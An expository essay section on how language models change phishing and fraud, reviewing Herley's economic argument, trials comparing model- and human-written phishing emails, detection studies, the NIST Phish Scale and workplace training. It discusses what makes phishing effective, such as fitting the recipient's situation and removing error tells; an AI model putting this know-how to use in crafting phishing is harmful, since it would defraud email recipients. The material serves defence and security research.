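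The simplest explanation for the errors is that the scammers wrote poor English. A reformed scammer interviewed in Skillset's *A Reformed Nigerian Scammer You Can Trust* said that most scammers are not educated, "so they easily make mistakes". The most common errors in phishing are also typical of people still learning English, which would make them an odd choice for anyone planting mistakes to be noticed. In John's account, juniors wrote to strangers and people with better English took over once somebody replied, which would explain why the first email might be the worst written.

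That arrangement doesn't explain why the errors went uncorrected, since a fluent colleague could have fixed the template once and thousands of people would have received the better version. If the gangs didn't bother, they presumably thought the errors did them little harm. Herley's reasoning could explain this, because a scammer short of time to answer replies has no great need for more of them. So scammers most likely made the errors by accident and had little incentive to fix them.

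### Frauds in which a reply costs nothing

Herley's argument never applied to frauds in which handling a response is free. When a phishing email sends people to a copy of their bank's website, software records whatever they type. A sceptic who visits the page and leaves costs the fraudster nothing, so the fraudster has no reason to put sceptics off. With C at zero, the condition is met as soon as anyone pays, and the best message is the one that deceives the most people. Herley gives spam as an example where the cost is close to zero.

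He also points out that fraudsters who steal a password still have to get the money out. To empty accounts, they must recruit and manage money mules, people who let stolen funds pass through their own bank accounts. That labour comes after the fraudster has the password, and bad spelling in the email would not help them find accounts that are easy to empty.

The errors that Blythe and colleagues counted were mostly in emails impersonating banks. If those emails were meant to steal passwords, as bank phishing usually is, the senders gained nothing by putting people off, and the errors only made the emails less effective. Language models remove such errors without taking away anything useful to the fraudster.

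### When conversation becomes cheap

For frauds that do depend on conversation, language models can lower both the cost of writing messages and the cost of talking with people who reply. If only writing became cheaper, scammers would have little reason to abandon an outlandish story, because they would still have to answer everyone who replied. Cheaper conversation removes the reason for using such a story. In the invented example, the polished message becomes more profitable than the crude one once a reply costs less than $4.44, and two more people lose $2,000 each.

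In *LLMs and Phishing*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2023, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that the labour of persuading people who reply had always limited these frauds. With chatbots doing that work, one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of frauds at once. They argued that scammers could also tell subtler stories, which would deceive many more people than the one about the king of Nigeria.

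One of Herley's examples gives an idea of how large the effect could be. One person in 100 would pay the scammer, and pursuing someone costs a tenth of what a payer sends. Given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the scammer can tell which is which 90% of the time. This scammer earns most by pursuing 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of everyone else. If the cost falls to a hundredth of a payment and the scammer is no better at picking targets, the same formula gives 82% and 18%. More than twice as many people would lose money, and the scammer would pursue about 14 times as many people who wouldn't pay.

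The cost may not fall that far in every fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that in romance-baiting, where fraudsters build a relationship before asking for large sums, gangs hand the final stage to senior specialists. But scammers with a cheap chatbot can wait until that stage to decide who is worth a specialist's time, so they no longer need the first message to screen targets.

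Scambaiting gives scammers a new reason to be choosy. Scambaiters pose as victims to waste scammers' time and learn which bank accounts they use. Herley suggested in 2012 that flooding scammers with false replies could make their business unprofitable, and language models can now write those replies. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluated one such system over five months of conversations with real scammers.

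Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) modelled a contest between scammers and automated baiters in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. When they cut the scammers' cost per turn of conversation to a quarter, the share of conversations that scammers abandoned fell from 14% to zero, as Herley's reasoning would predict. Scammers abandoned more conversations as the share of baiters rose, from under 1% when 5% of their contacts were baiters to 78% when 80% were. They began to lose money once baiters made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts. Genuine victims whom the scammers reached were little safer, and about half of them paid across most of the range of baiter shares. Satyam and colleagues chose many of the model's values by assumption and treat its thresholds as properties of the model, not forecasts.

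An outlandish first email would not protect scammers from baiters, because a program that answers fraudulent messages can answer absurd ones too. If 100 baiters replied to each message in the invented example, the share of repliers who pay would fall from 8% to 4% for the crude message, but only from 1% to 0.9% for the polished one. Scammers who want to avoid baiters would do better to test people during the conversation, as the scammers in the model do.

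## Generic phishing emails written by language models and by people

If errors were a weak warning sign that many people missed, correcting them should raise click rates only a little. None of the trials described here tested this directly by sending the same email with and without errors. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether a language model could match a skilled person, so they compared its emails with error-free ones written by people. Only the smallest trial included ordinary phishing emails.

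### Against ordinary phishing

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at Harvard and split them at random into four groups. Every email used Starbucks as bait. The first group received an existing phishing email, apparently from a scam about a gift from a friend. The second received an offer of a $25 gift card written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers wrote the third group's offer themselves, following the V-Triad, a set of expert rules for making a phishing email credible and relevant to its recipient. They used the same rules to steer GPT-4 in writing the fourth group's offer.

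| Email | Clicked, share of everyone sent it | Clicked, share of active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| V-Triad and GPT-4 | 43% | 81% |

Only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up message, and some students said they seldom checked their email. The second column therefore leaves out anyone who neither clicked nor answered, which removes almost half of the fourth group. This makes the emails look more persuasive than they were, because everyone who clicked is counted, while people who read the email and ignored it are counted only if they replied later. A later article by members of the team, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, gives single rates of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the two together, which are midpoints of the ranges above rather than rates measured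 in any group.

The comparison between the existing email and GPT-4's comes closest to showing the effect of better prose, but it is weak evidence. Each group had about 28 people, so the click rates of 19% and 30% represent roughly five and eight clicks. A difference of three clicks could easily be due to chance, and the two emails also used different stories.

The V-Triad's lead over GPT-4 is too large to be due to chance, but grammar can't explain it, since GPT-4's English was also clean. The researchers' email carried a logo and mentioned Harvard students, while GPT-4's had no logo and never named the university, although the researchers had asked for it. About a year later the gap had disappeared, at least for tailored messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) describes a trial, first released in 2024, in which AI and human experts both reached 54%.

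Heiding and colleagues also asked people why they had or hadn't clicked. Some mentioned the writing, including one who said "the copy reads fine without errors". But the answers often contradicted each other. The free gift attracted some people and made others suspicious.

### One email from each author

In October 2023, IBM's X-Force security team tested a human-written phishing email and one written by ChatGPT on staff at a global healthcare company, which TechRepublic reported was based in Canada. Each email went to 800 employees, according to VentureBeat's *IBM X-Force pits ChatGPT against humans*. The click rate was 14% for the human-written email and 11% for ChatGPT's. Staff reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often, 59% compared with 51%.

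If both click rates are shares of 800 people, they represent 112 and 88 clicks. Two equally persuasive emails would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. The gap in reporting is much harder to attribute to chance.

The larger problem is that the emails were about different topics. The human team found a blog post about the company's new wellness programme and wrote a short survey about the programme that addressed recipients by name. ChatGPT's email was about career advancement and had a longer, more promotional subject line. Stephanie Carruthers, who led the project, attributed the human team's win to emotional intelligence, personalisation and a succinct subject line. She may be right, but a wellness survey might have done better than a careers email regardless of who wrote them.

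The company may not have been typical either. IBM had arranged to run the trial at three organisations, but two withdrew after reading the emails because they expected too many staff to fall for them, so it went ahead only where managers were less worried.

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, ran a much bigger trial with the same difficulty. In April and May 2024 they sent about 36,700 test emails, one per employee, at three companies based mainly in Central Europe. Half the employees received an email designed by the researchers, which said their account was blocked until they set up multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The other half received an invitation to a company survey, which the free version of ChatGPT had written using public information about the company. Weinz and colleagues report clicks as a share of people who opened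 the email, but the table gives them as a share of everyone who was sent it.

| Company | Account warning (human) | Company survey (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, 50–250 staff | 9.5% (2 of 21) | 44.4% (8 of 18) |
| Finance, about 1,500 staff | 2.1% (12 of 567) | 21.2% (125 of 589) |
| Manufacturing, over 30,000 staff | 5.3% (936 of 17,751) | 2.8% (499 of 17,753) |

The model's email drew ten times as many clicks as the human one at the finance company, but only about half as many at the manufacturer. Weinz and colleagues suggest that the finance staff ignored the human email's account warning because they already had the extra login check. They also suspect that the model's survey, with its single topic, could not interest the manufacturer's scattered workforce. Across the companies combined, the human email had a higher click rate, 5.2% to 3.4%, but only because the manufacturer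 received 97% of the emails. The researchers chose not to run a statistical test on the difference because the human email demanded urgent action, while the model's invited people to do something optional.

### Why a thousand more recipients would not help

A click rate depends on the whole email, including its topic, subject line, sender and layout. If each writer supplies one email on a different topic, the gap between their click rates reflects differences between the writers, differences between the topics, and chance variation in how well each draft turned out. Sending the emails to more recipients would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't separate these three effects.

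The topic of a phishing email can easily affect how many people fall for it more than who wrote it or how skilled they were. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* summarises a large study of workplace training in which 1.8% of staff fell for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% fell for one about the vacation policy.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared phishing emails written by a person and by GPT-4 on the same topics. The security staff of a large American university sent the test emails to 9,129 employees. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails from identical instructions: a supervisor's request for details about professional development, an offer of eyewear for a coming solar eclipse, and a job offer. The researchers then lightly edited the human emails so that sender, subject matter,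 personalisation and urgency matched across the two sets. The table shows results as shares of everyone who was sent each email.

| Topic | Clicked, human | Clicked, GPT-4 | Entered data, human | Entered data, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

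Excluding the eclipse topic, the click rates were almost equal, at 13.1% for the human author and 13.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4's overall lead came entirely from the eclipse email, and chance would produce a lead that large about 7% of the time. By contrast, the human author's click rate varied almost fivefold depending on the topic.

More recipients opened GPT-4's eclipse email than the human version (40% against 36%), and more of those who opened it clicked (26% against 18%), so the subject line and the text both seem to have helped. But there was only one draft from each author on each topic, so it is impossible to tell whether GPT-4 is good at writing about events or the professional wrote a weaker email than usual. Several drafts per author on every topic would settle that.

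The university's figures also show that a gap of three percentage points, like the one between IBM's two emails, can mean little. The click rates of the three human-written emails had a standard deviation of about nine points. If that is typical, two emails by the same person on randomly chosen topics would commonly differ by ten points or more.

The tie in the university trial shows that a model available in 2024 could stand in for a communications professional. This matters most to fraudsters who could never have written that well themselves, but the trial did not include the kind of email they would have written unaided. Because the model and the professional both wrote clean English, their tie is no evidence of how much errors used to reduce a fraudster's chances of success.

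Bethany and colleagues sent a follow-up survey to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 replied. Some said they had checked the email for typos or odd symbols before going ahead, and finding none may have reassured them. The researchers had sent the emails from internal university addresses, which respondents rated as the strongest influence on their trust, at 4.77 out of 5.

### Rates from different organisations

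The results for model-written emails were 30% at Harvard in 2023, 11% at IBM's healthcare company, 12% at the university and 3% across the three European companies. These differences don't show that people are getting wiser, because the tests were run under different conditions. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* enrolled people who had agreed to receive marketing emails, and sent the email again three days later to anyone who hadn't clicked. The European finance and manufacturing companies put a warning banner on external mail. The university's test emails skipped the filters and were sent from inside the university.

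Researchers also calculate click rates from different totals. GPT-4's 12.2% at the university is a share of the people sent an email, and the same clicks are 24.4% of the people who opened one. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which compares test campaigns across organisations, reports that click rates vary greatly by industry and by the scenario in the email. Within the European trial alone, the same model and much the same procedure produced click rates from under 3% to over 40%, although the highest is based on 18 people.

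A comparison between a human and a model is therefore worth something only within one organisation, at one time, with recipients assigned at random.

### Hoxhunt's series

The most quoted evidence that models now write more effective phishing emails than people comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. Hoxhunt reported that its AI's emails were 31% less effective than its human team's in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025.

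These figures are ratios, so they could have risen because the AI improved or because the human team got worse. If the team's emails caught 4% of recipients in 2023, the AI's caught about 2.8%. If the team stayed at 4%, the AI must have reached about 5% by 2025. But Hoxhunt would have reported the same 24% lead if the AI had stayed at 2.8% and the team had slipped to 2.2%. The series also doesn't hold constant the topics, the recipients, the underlying model or the instructions Hoxhunt's staff gave it. Hoxhunt gains customers if companies believe that AI phishing is getting worse, which is a reason to treat the figures with caution but not to dismiss them.

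It is plausible that AI has gained on Hoxhunt's team, since models have improved a lot since 2023 and by 2024 had already caught up with human experts at tailored messages. But better spelling can't explain the gain, because the models of 2023 already wrote nearly faultless English and still lost to the team. If Hoxhunt is right, its AI improved at something else, perhaps choosing what to write about or matching the message to the person.

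### How much malicious email models write

Trials show what language models can do for fraudsters, but until 2025 the evidence on whether fraudsters used them was mostly anecdotal.

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with the security company Barracuda to study hundreds of thousands of real emails that its systems had caught. Nobody can tell for certain whether a model wrote a given email, so the researchers measured how often their three detectors were wrong. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers counted any of those that a detector flagged as false alarms. They also tested the detectors on machine-written emails they had generated themselves. All three detectors showed a steady rise in machine-written emails after ChatGPT's release. By April 2025,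 according to the most precise detector, models had written at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks someone senior for a payment.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that machine-written emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than those written by people, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of one message, probably so senders could see which wording got past filters or drew more clicks. In Wang's Columbia news article *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025), Hao said attackers were mainly reducing typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies".

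This is the best evidence that real fraudsters are removing the warning sign, but it has a weakness. A detector probably recognizes a model's writing more easily when it is polished and formal, so the emails it flags would look that way even if fraudsters also used models to write sloppier ones.

The two shares allow a rough estimate of how useful errors still are as a warning sign. Suppose that 62% of human-written phishing emails contain errors, as in the 2009 collection that Blythe and colleagues analysed, and that machine-written ones contain none. If models write 14% of phishing emails, 53% of all phishing emails still contain errors. If models write 51%, 30% do. Suppose also that 10% of genuine emails contain errors and that one email in 20 is phishing. Before models, finding an error would have raised the chance that an email was phishing from 5% to 25%. Now it would raise it to 22%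 in the first case and 14% in the second. The true decline is probably steeper, because the fraudsters with the worst English gain the most from using a model and are likely to have switched first.

Other companies give very different shares. A 2025 review, *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing*, repeats a figure from KnowBe4, another training company, that 82% of phishing emails use language models. Hoxhunt put AI-generated phishing at less than 5% of the attacks it saw for most of 2025 and said it rose 14-fold late in the year, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026). If that multiple applies to the share, 4% would have become 56%.

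These figures can't all measure the same thing, because each company sees different mail and decides for itself what counts as AI-written, which could be anything from a message written entirely by a model to one in which a model corrected a sentence. The estimate from Hao and colleagues deserves the most weight because they measured their false alarms. But it is more than a year and a half old, and the late surge in Hoxhunt's figures suggests that it is now too low.

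### Whether people can recognise machine-written text

In a survey reported in HCAMag's *Is AI-powered phishing outsmarting your employees?*, 33% of workers said the grammar and writing in suspicious messages had improved over the past year. They were describing messages they already suspected, so the figure is weak evidence about the ones that fooled them. In the same survey, 42% had at least once trusted a message because it sounded like a colleague.

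It is much easier to notice that phishing emails have improved in general than to judge a single email. Weinz and colleagues cite research in which people could hardly tell machine-written content from human work. Bethany and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which participants judged whether emails were authentic. It used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The human-written phishing emails deceived more participants than GPT-3's did, yet participants felt more confident about identifying the human-written ones.

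Carruthers drew a different lesson from IBM's trial. She wanted companies to drop the idea that all phishing has bad grammar, and to teach staff that length and complexity are warning signs. The evidence for this new warning sign is that staff reported one long-winded email more often than one short email on another subject. A fraudster can also ask a model for a shorter email, so this sign would be even easier to remove than errors were.

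Even if people could recognise machine-written text perfectly, this would help them spot phishing only if fraudsters used models more than honest senders, who also use them. Suppose that models write 20% of genuine email, an invented figure, and that one email in 20 is phishing. If models write 51% of phishing, the chance that a machine-written email is phishing is 12%, up from 5% for any email. If they write 14%, the chance falls to 3.6%, and machine-written prose becomes a slight sign that the email is genuine.

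Real readers would do worse than that. Consider a reader who suspects a model in 60% of machine-written emails and wrongly suspects one in 30% of human-written ones. Even if models wrote half of all phishing, an email this reader suspected would have only about a 6% chance of being phishing, up from 5%. The reader would also suspect people writing in a second language, who may have used a model to stop readers from mistaking their errors for fraud.

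Software could recognise machine-written messages instead. Bethany and colleagues suggest that email systems might label them, and Weinz and colleagues add that a company could promise its staff never to use a model to write internal announcements. A machine-written message claiming to be one would then be suspect, even if honest people elsewhere used models to write their emails. Weinz and colleagues call this an educated guess and warn that detectors make mistakes and need constant updating. The approach would also miss fraudulent announcements written by hand.

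## Whether a message fits the recipient's situation

In the trial at an American university, the click rate varied almost fivefold with the topic of the email. One likely reason is that some emails fit the recipients' situation better than others. The email that drew the most clicks was a supervisor's request for details about professional development, which staff might well expect at work.

Fit is easy to confuse with personalisation, the use of facts about the recipient in the text. A notice about an undelivered parcel fits anyone waiting for a parcel, even if it names nobody. An email that gives the recipient's name and address may still have nothing to do with what they are doing. *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* (Wash, Nthala and Rader, 2021) describes one such email, which appeared to come from Amazon and demanded money for a purchase. The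 recipient hadn't bought anything for a while, checked the account on Amazon's own website, and found nothing owing.

Personalising a message can help it fit the recipient's situation, but a message can also fit by chance. If 3% of people are waiting for a parcel on a given day, a fraudster who sends the same parcel notice to a million people will reach 30,000 whom it fits, without knowing anything about them.

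### How experts come to suspect an email

Rick Wash, then a researcher at Michigan State University, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020) describes three stages. In the first, the experts took the email at face value and tried to work out what it was asking and how it related to the rest of their lives. As they read, they noticed small things that seemed off and became uneasy. Then something, usually a link they were supposed to click, reminded them that phishing could explain the oddities. In the second stage, they looked for technical details that would show whether the email was phishing. In the third, they deleted or reported it.

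Most official advice about addresses and links concerns the second stage. Jisc's *How to become an expert phish-spotter* (2020), a summary for British universities and colleges of Wash's work, points out that the experts made these checks only after something had prompted them to look carefully. They correctly passed most emails as harmless on instinct.

The first stage depends largely on whether the message fits the recipient's situation. Wash gives examples in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021). The experts noticed typos in a professional email, but also the lack of typos in an email from a busy executive. They also noticed when a bank emailed account information instead of its usual notice that a secure message was waiting, and when someone emailed about a matter they would normally have mentioned in person first. Only a reader who knows how the executive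 writes and what the bank usually does can spot these signs. A fraudster who uses a language model to remove typos eliminates the first sign, but could create the second when impersonating the executive.

Wash asked only about emails that the experts had caught, so his interviews can't show how often the experts noticed something odd and carried on anyway. People reconstructing their reasoning afterwards may also make it sound more orderly than it was.

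### What other people know about their own mail

Wash found a similar process among people without security training. Almost all of them noticed several problems with a fake email and felt uncomfortable about it. They had more trouble remembering that phishing might be the explanation, because genuine emails are often odd too. A boss may be having a bad day, or a bank may have changed its policies. The people who were good at spotting phishing told Wash about specific incidents they had heard of at work or in the news.

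Wash and colleagues surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise, each of whom described one suspicious email. When asked what had stood out, 76% chose the email's request for action, 52% its topic, and 41% mistakes or poor quality. Nearly all (95%) said they hadn't been expecting the email, and only 12% had dealt with the sender before.

The 95% figure probably overstates how often phishing emails are unexpected. A phishing email that arrived when its recipient was expecting such a message was more likely to succeed, and people can't describe a phishing email they never recognised. Many genuine emails are unexpected too, and the survey did not cover those.

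Even so, people might sensibly rely on their expectations. Suppose that 95% of phishing emails and 50% of genuine ones are unexpected, and that one email in 20 is phishing. An unexpected email then has about a 9% chance of being phishing, up from 5%, while an expected one has only about a 0.5% chance. In the earlier example, clean prose lowered the chance only to 3.4%, so being expected is a much better reason to trust an email than being well written. But a phishing email that fits the recipient's situation will benefit from that trust. If language models made tailoring so easy that half of all phishing emails were expected, being expected would no longer help readers distinguish phishing from genuine email.

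In the survey, 73% took some step to investigate. The most common was to look more closely at the sender's address, which 36% did. Only 12% examined a link, and over a third of those did so by clicking it. Some people looked beyond the email, with 18% asking someone else's opinion, 9% going to the supposed sender's website, 6% trying to phone the sender, and 1% speaking to the sender face to face.

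One respondent knew at once that a bill was fake because the company named on it was a client, which paid them. Another got a fraud alert by email, eventually rang the company on a familiar number, and learned that the alert was genuine but badly put together. Checking with the supposed sender can therefore confirm that a message is genuine as well as expose a fraudulent one, however well the message is written. Wash and colleagues point out that spam filters can't check with the sender and have no information about what the recipient was expecting.

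People may never check a message that fits their situation. For *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash recruited 31 non-IT staff at a large university and sent each a fake email that appeared to come from the IT department. It announced a change to the technology that the person had said they used most. Sixteen of the 31 tried to log in on the fake page that followed. In interviews two or three days after the email was sent, only six remembered the login page. Surveys of fraud victims could miss some stolen passwords because victims may not remember such a page.

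One participant, whom Nthala and Wash call Alice, grouped her inbox by sender and noticed that this email wasn't grouped with the others she had received from IT. She also disliked clicking on links, but she clicked because she had recently argued with her boss about not acting on an email. Another participant, Bob, asked his colleagues whether they had received the email. A real policy change would have gone to all of them, so when he learned that not all of them had received it, he concluded that it was phishing.

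People also avoid some fraud without becoming suspicious, because the message doesn't fit their situation. The participants glanced at the sender's name and the subject to decide whether an email was relevant, and deleted many irrelevant ones without reading them. Nthala and Wash think this stops many phishing emails that nobody identifies as phishing.

### The NIST Phish Scale

Organisations that send test phishing emails need to know whether a low click rate means that staff are alert or that the email was easy to spot. NIST developed its Phish Scale to help them judge this. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to use it.

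The assessor first counts every instance of the 23 listed tells, so three spelling mistakes count as three. Up to eight is "few", nine to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many". Then someone who knows the recipients' work scores five aspects of fit, which NIST calls premise alignment, at 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

1. how closely the email imitates a workplace process
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' work
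3. how well it matches current events, inside or outside the workplace
4. how much it makes people worry about the consequences of not clicking
5. how much training or warning the recipients have had about such emails

The fit rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, so it ranges from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The two results together indicate how hard the email is to spot.

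| | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tells | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some tells | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many tells | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

An email with 11 tells, five of them spelling or grammar errors, moves from "some" tells to "few" if a language model corrects the errors. This raises its rating from moderately to very difficult to spot if its fit with the recipient's situation is medium, but an email with strong fit was already rated very difficult. If the scale is right, correcting errors makes an email little harder to spot when it already fits well and has few other tells.

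The first evidence for the scale came from seven test emails that NIST had sent to its own staff. In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) counted the warning signs in each email and judged how well it fit the recipients' situation. The click rates are the share of everyone sent the email who clicked.

| Email | Tells | Fit | Included recipient's name | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
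| Safety notice from the director | 7 | Strong | Yes | 49.3% |
| Warning about websites visited | 14 | Strong | No | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | Strong | Yes | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | Yes | 11.6% |
| Valentine's card | 13 | Weak | No | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | Yes | 9.1% |
| Compromised security token | 12 | Medium | Yes | 8.7% |

The three emails with strong fit had the three highest click rates. If fit had nothing to do with clicking, that would happen only one time in 35. The number of tells predicted clicks less well. Emails with fewer tells tended to get more clicks, but the rank correlation was only −0.5, which could easily be due to chance with seven emails. The warning about websites had 14 tells, more than all but one of the others, and over 40% of recipients still clicked. Fit did not predict clicks among the other four emails either, as the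 Valentine's card did slightly better than two emails with medium fit despite its weaker fit.

The table also shows that a message can fit its recipients' situation without being personalised. The warning about websites addressed nobody by name, but it accused people of something that could cost them their jobs, and they knew that NIST scanned its logs. The security-token email gave each recipient's full name, but about 43% of staff had no token. The warning's click rate was five times as high, although it went to a single department of about 70 people, while the token email went to about 5,000 staff across the organisation.

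This is weak evidence that the scale predicts click rates, because Steves and colleagues used these same click rates to decide where "few" tells ended and "some" began, and they judged the fit themselves after the emails had gone out. *Not All Victims Are Created Equal* (Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, 2024) reports a separate test at a university, where difficulty scores closely matched click rates. But the test used only four phishing emails, and two of the three researchers had written the scale's user guide. Steves and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring fit is a matter of judgement.

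The scale also counts some features both as warning signs and as signs of fit. If an email imitates a work process, it gains a warning sign, which should make it easier to spot, and a higher score for fit, which should make it harder. Steves and colleagues acknowledge that one feature can attract one reader and alert another. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) had found this among NIST staff. People whose work matched an email's story noticed what made it convincing and discounted what was suspicious. Those who clicked worried about seeming unresponsive, while those who did not click worried about downloading malicious software.

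A NIST presentation gives ten click rates from test emails, ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%. Such large differences make it hard to tell from click rates alone whether an organisation's staff are getting better at spotting phishing.

### The MacEwan University payment

In 2017 someone claiming to be a construction contractor emailed an employee at MacEwan University, in Canada, and asked the university to send the contractor's payments to a different account. The university paid almost $12 million into accounts that criminals controlled. According to Route Fifty, the university discovered the fraud when the real contractor called a week later to ask when the money would arrive.

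Spelling would have been a poor guide here, since genuine contractors make mistakes too. The sender's address might have revealed the fraud if the fraudster had used a lookalike, but not if they had taken over the contractor's real account. The message's fit with the university's situation helped the fraudster, because the university really did pay this contractor.

An email's score on the Phish Scale depends heavily on how well it fits the recipient's situation. Suppose an assessor gives the email 8 for imitating a workplace process, 8 for relevance, 6 for matching current events (the building work), and 2 for the worry it causes, then subtracts 4 for training. The total is 20, a strong score. At a university with no building work, relevance might drop to 2 and current events to 0, and the same email would get a weak score of 8.

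The most useful warning sign was the request itself. Suppose one supplier email in 10,000 is fraudulent, and half of the fraudulent emails ask for payment to a new account, compared with one in 1,000 genuine ones. In a million emails, 50 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 genuine ones would make this request. An email that makes it therefore has about a 5% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 0.01% for supplier emails in general.

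A 5% chance of losing $12 million is an average loss of about $600,000, which easily justifies calling the contractor on a number already on file. The risk doesn't justify refusing the request, because about 19 in 20 of these requests are genuine. A language model can't remove this warning sign, because the fraudster has to supply a new account number to get the money.

### What training achieves

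In the most common form of workplace training, anyone who clicks on a test email sees a page explaining what they missed. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) summarises earlier research on training in general, which had mixed results. A training video made no difference in a study of 101 people. In a study of 40 people, a game helped but training material from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) did not. One institution's training programme, tested on 892 people, had no effect over ten days but had one over 63 days. Another study found that targeted training worked and generic training didn't.

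In the large workplace study that Expert Insights summarised in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, staff were about 17 times as likely to fall for the email about the vacation policy as for the one about a password. A training programme would have to be very effective to make as much difference as the choice of email did.

Hydari and colleagues found that clicking and seeing the training page made people somewhat more likely to click on the next email, and that the size of the increase depended on what the page contained. When the page had none of the features they examined, the increase was about 6.2 percentage points. When it used emotion or explained the mental shortcuts that had led people to click, the increase fell to about 1.3 points, and when it also urged them to report suspicious emails, the increase almost disappeared. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email were associated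 with a slightly larger increase.

That last result casts doubt on training built around lists of tells. But only about three of the 17 campaigns had pages that didn't mark the tells, so the comparison rests on very few emails, and the pages weren't randomly assigned. People who spent longer on the page were also more likely to click again than those who closed it quickly (an increase of 8.0 points versus 6.9). Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page teaches people that clicking has no consequences.

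Repeated clicking was also more common when the next email used similar tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. After a click, the chance of clicking on the next email rose by about 4 percentage points if the two emails shared no tactics, and by about 11 if they shared them all. People seem to be susceptible to particular tactics, and a page about one email may do little to change that.

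These findings don't show that training is useless. Hydari and colleagues compared people who had clicked with people who hadn't in an organisation that already had a training programme, without comparing that organisation to one with no programme. Steves and colleagues also point out that a steady click rate can hide improvement if the test emails are getting harder.

Training may also be more useful for the reports it encourages than for the clicks it prevents. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people reported 5.62% of the test emails. At that rate, a phishing email sent to 5,000 people would draw about 280 reports, and a security team might need only a few to warn everyone else. Clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of reporting the next email by about 0.8 percentage points, a small but useful effect when so few people report anything.

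What the training teaches may matter too. In their review of earlier research, Hydari and colleagues say that newer approaches, such as mindfulness training and game-like incentives for reporting, can improve people's knowledge and behaviour, but that the effects may fade and may not carry over to other kinds of email. Wash and colleagues recommend teaching people to use what they already know about their own mail, check before acting, and ask others for help. Their survey found that people do these things, but did not test whether training would make them do so more often or more successfully.

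Even after effective training, an organization can remain at risk if one person's mistake is enough for a fraud to succeed. Suppose that 12 people in a finance office can each change a supplier's bank details, that a fraudster writes to all of them, and that each has a 10% chance of being deceived, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them makes the change is 72%. Training that halved each person's risk would reduce that chance to 46%.

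## Tailored messages when tailoring costs almost nothing

A message can fit its recipient by luck, or because a fraudster researched that person and tailored it to them. Tailoring used to take time, and a stranger was unlikely to make the effort, so people had some reason to trust a message that showed signs of it.

### Effort as a tell

An email that could have gone to anyone took its sender no effort, which is one reason to distrust a greeting such as "Dear Valued Customer". Details about the recipient are reassuring, and that reassurance is justified as long as including them takes a fraudster much more effort than it takes a genuine sender. For a long time it did. A colleague already knows which project the recipient is working on, and a bank has the customer's name on file, but a stranger has to look these things up for every recipient, most of whom will never pay. Labour therefore limited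 tailoring much as it limited the answering of replies in Herley's account.

The emails that Parsons and colleagues tested suggest that personal details were much better evidence that an email was genuine than clean spelling was. Fifteen of the 25 genuine emails were personalised (60%), compared with two of the 25 phishing emails (8%). At those rates, if one email in 20 is phishing, a personalised email has a 0.7% chance of being phishing and an impersonal one an 11% chance.

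The 50 emails that Parsons and colleagues chose are not a sample of anyone's inbox, but real phishing seems to have been about as impersonal. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, sampled 6,000 phishing emails reported to the APWG since September 2023. They had three language models classify the emails and checked some of the results against two people's judgments. The models labelled 3,937 emails as targeted but found personal details in only 8.6% of those. The researchers' definition of a targeted email included personalisation, so these results are hard to reconcile and the 8.6% is a rough figure.

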